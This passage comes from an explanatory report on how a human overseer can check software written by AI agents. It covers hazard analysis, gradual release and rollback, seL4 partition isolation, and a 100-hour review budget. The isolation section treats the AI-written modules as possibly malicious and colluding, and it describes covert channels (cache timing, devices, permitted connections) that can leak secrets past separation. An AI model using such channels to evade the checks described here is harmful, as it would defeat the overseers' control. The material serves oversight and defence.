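The methods described so far depend on knowing what to look for. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a hazard analysis that starts from the outcomes an organisation cannot accept and then identifies how the system could cause them. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that studying components separately works only if they behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops, and interact in ways that can be examined one pair of components at a time.

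One example is the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were supposed to detect touchdown so the software could shut off the engines. Unfolding the legs produced false touchdown signals. Engineers expected these, but the software's requirements didn't mention them. The software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Google has used the method since 2020. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, describe its use on a planned system for showing closed roads on Google Maps:

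1. *Name the losses and the dangerous states that lead to them.* Users lose trust if the map doesn't match the real closures.
2. *Draw what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets.* A program compares each new list of closures with the previous list and sends the differences to the map.
3. *Ask when each action would be unsafe.* The program might leave out an action, take the wrong one, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Here, it might fail to add a closure that is missing from the map.
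4. *Ask how that could happen.*

Suppose 25th Street first appears in list 2. The program tries to add the closure to the map, but the request fails. List 3 also contains 25th Street, so the program finds no difference between the two lists for that street and never tries again. Every component works as designed, but the design assumes that the previous list matches the map, and the program gets no feedback from the map.

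Reviewers had already approved this design. In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein recalls that an hour and a half with the developers revealed about three such gaps. The analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing the defects after release would have taken months. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024) reports that analysing some of the company's most complex systems took weeks of engineers' time per system and found hundreds of dangerous scenarios.

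Most of this evidence comes from people who promote the method. Leveson and Thomas, who developed and teach it, write that in every comparison it found everything older techniques found, and more, with less work. None of these accounts reports how many hazards the analyses missed. The method also depends on people to name the losses and to know how the system actually works. Even so, unlike the other methods, it can suggest properties that nobody had thought to prove or test.

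### Releasing gradually and rolling back

Some failures will appear only in real use. An organisation can limit the damage by giving a new version to a few users first, watching for problems, and returning to the old version if necessary.

A small release may miss rare faults. Suppose a bank handles 200,000 transfers a day and sends 1% of them through a new version. If one transfer in 10,000 goes wrong, the bank should expect 1.4 bad transfers in a week and has about a 25% chance of seeing none (0.9999¹⁴⁰⁰⁰). After a full release, 20 transfers a day would go wrong. A 1% release is also a poor test for overload, because the new version never carries the full load.

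Monitoring can miss common faults too. *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?* (Barletta, Cinque and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that deliberately corrupted the data used by Kubernetes, a system that runs and manages other programs across many computers. Of about 9,000 injected errors, 24% left programs with too few or too many resources, 4% caused network problems and 3% caused failures across the whole system. In more than 85% of the experiments, the user received no error message. Even if that includes all of the 69% that were harmless, at least 16% of the experiments must have caused failures without an error message, which is more than half of the 31% that caused failures.

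A delay before a change helps only if someone uses it to check the change. In 2021, wrong usage data led a Google system to plan a cut in an important service's computing capacity, much as in the quota outage described earlier. The system waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could object, but it sent no notice of the plan, and the cut caused a major outage.

Klein and colleagues list several ways a rollback can fail. Two teams may each expect the other to respond to the alert, or the engineer on duty may blame the errors on unusual traffic. The rollback may wait in a queue behind ordinary releases. The old version may need a service that someone switched off after the new version stopped using it. An overseer should therefore ask the team to rehearse a rollback before the release.

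Some harm is also permanent. If a bank restores last week's software, people who saw a manager's salary will still know it, and the bank may not recover money that has already left its accounts.

### Limiting which modules can interact

All these methods become easier if fewer modules can affect one another. In the earlier example, 200 modules formed 19,900 pairs. If the designers put them in 20 isolated groups of ten and allow 40 connections between groups, only 940 items need examining, made up of 900 pairs inside groups and the 40 connections. Longer chains of influence can still run between groups, but they have to pass through those connections.

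A promise not to interfere is weak protection against a faulty or malicious module. The seL4 kernel instead enforces separation by putting programs in partitions and letting each program use only the memory and connections it has permission to use. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code keep partitions from learning each other's secrets except through permitted connections. They assumed that all the software in the partitions is malicious, works together and knows the entire system's code. An overseer can therefore rely on this separation without trusting the AI that wrote the modules.

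The proof took about 51 person-months and 27,756 lines, according to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015). An earlier proof had shown that the C code follows an abstract specification, so Murray and colleagues could prove secrecy for the much simpler specification and carry the result over to the code. They estimate that this saved about nine-tenths of the effort. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation announced that the proof of confidentiality also covers 64-bit Arm processors.

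The proof applies only to certain configurations. Partitions have to take turns on a fixed schedule, for instance, because a partition could otherwise send a signal by giving up its turn early. Murray and colleagues also had to forbid some normal features between partitions, including messages that make the sender wait until the receiver is ready. The sender learns something about the receiver from the wait, so a connection meant to be one-way carries information both ways.

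Even a correct configuration leaves some channels open:

- **Timing.** Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. One program can fill the cache, and the next program then finds that its own data take longer to read. If two programs take turns 100 times a second and each turn carries one bit, a salary of up to £131,071 needs 17 bits and leaks in less than a fifth of a second. Real channels are noisier than this.
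- **Devices.** Some devices read and write memory without going through the processor. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly.
- **Permitted connections.** The kernel controls which partitions can send messages, but not whether both sides mean the same thing by a zero.
- **The outside world.** Isolating the two payroll modules would not stop readers from combining their published totals.

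Closing the timing channel requires either giving each program its own part of the cache, or clearing the cache and waiting a fixed time before the next program runs. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that most processors lack some of the necessary instructions. An experimental processor now has them, but the proof that seL4 can use them to stop timing leaks isn't finished.

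Sison also describes a gap in seL4's own interface. The code provably follows the abstract specification, but nobody has proved that this specification provides all the behavior described in the reference manual for programmers. His team has almost completed such proofs for a few operations. Until these proofs cover the whole interface, a proof about a program running on seL4 may rely on behavior that nobody has proved the kernel provides.

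Adopting isolation also takes work. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) notes that seL4 was still not widely deployed more than a decade after its verification, and argues that developers need ordinary services as well, such as files and network connections. It presents LionsOS, an operating system that provides these services through many small modules on top of seL4.

### Matching methods to failures

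The cases so far suggest which method is most likely to find each kind of interaction failure before release. These pairings are judgements, since no study has compared all the methods on the same system.

| Kind of failure | Most promising method | What a person has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different ranges or meanings for a value | Testing the systems against each other | The right result when they disagree |
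| Features that contradict each other | Proof from the contracts | Which feature takes priority |
| Features that defeat a wider goal | Hazard analysis, then proof | The outcome to prevent |
| Unstated expectations about speed | Simulation with long delays | Realistic delays |
| Actions in an unexpected order | Simulation under faults | What must stay true throughout |
| Lost or conflicting settings | Testing with the planned settings | The settings and their intended effects |
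| Overload that outlasts its cause | Load tests that include a deliberate pause | Realistic traffic and a recovery plan |
| Secrets revealed by combined outputs | Hazard analysis, then proof about all outputs together | Who can see which outputs |

Gradual release is not in the table because it comes after these methods and limits the harm from whatever they miss.

### Dividing 100 hours of review

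Suppose AI agents have written a payment system for a small bank. Its 50,000 lines of code are divided into 40 modules, in four isolated groups for the customer app, payments, the ledger and reports. The agents have proved that each module meets its contract, and a proof checker has confirmed that the contracts fit together. The overseer has 100 hours. At the reading speeds assumed earlier, reading all the code would take 167 hours, and reading only the 40 contracts would take 133.

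One reasonable division is:

| Task | Hours | How the time is spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard analysis | 26 | The same time as Google's road-closure analysis |
| Global properties | 14 | Ten hours reading 300 lines of statements and definitions, four judging examples |
| Boundaries between groups | 20 | Five 100-line contracts and a 100-line list of permitted connections |
| Connectors to outside systems | 8 | Reading 2,400 lines of code |
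| Testing systems against each other | 10 | Judging 15 discrepancies at 40 minutes each |
| Simulation under faults | 12 | Six hours choosing checks and disruptions, six studying the results |
| Gradual release | 10 | Setting alerts and limits, and rehearsing a rollback |

The hazard analysis should come first, because its results help decide which properties to prove, which faults to simulate and which alerts to set. The 26 hours set aside for it may be too few, since errors in a payment system can do more damage than errors in a list of closed roads. The connectors have separate hours because many of the repairs in Tang's study were in connectors.

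The division depends on the isolation between groups. Without it, any of the 40 modules might affect any other, and the overseer could not safely read the contracts of only five.

Later changes should take much less time to check. If an agent rewrites one module, machines can repeat the proofs, tests and simulations, and the overseer only needs to read the boundary contracts that changed. But if the change gives the system a new action, such as refunding money automatically, the overseer should repeat the hazard analysis for that action, even if every old proof still succeeds.
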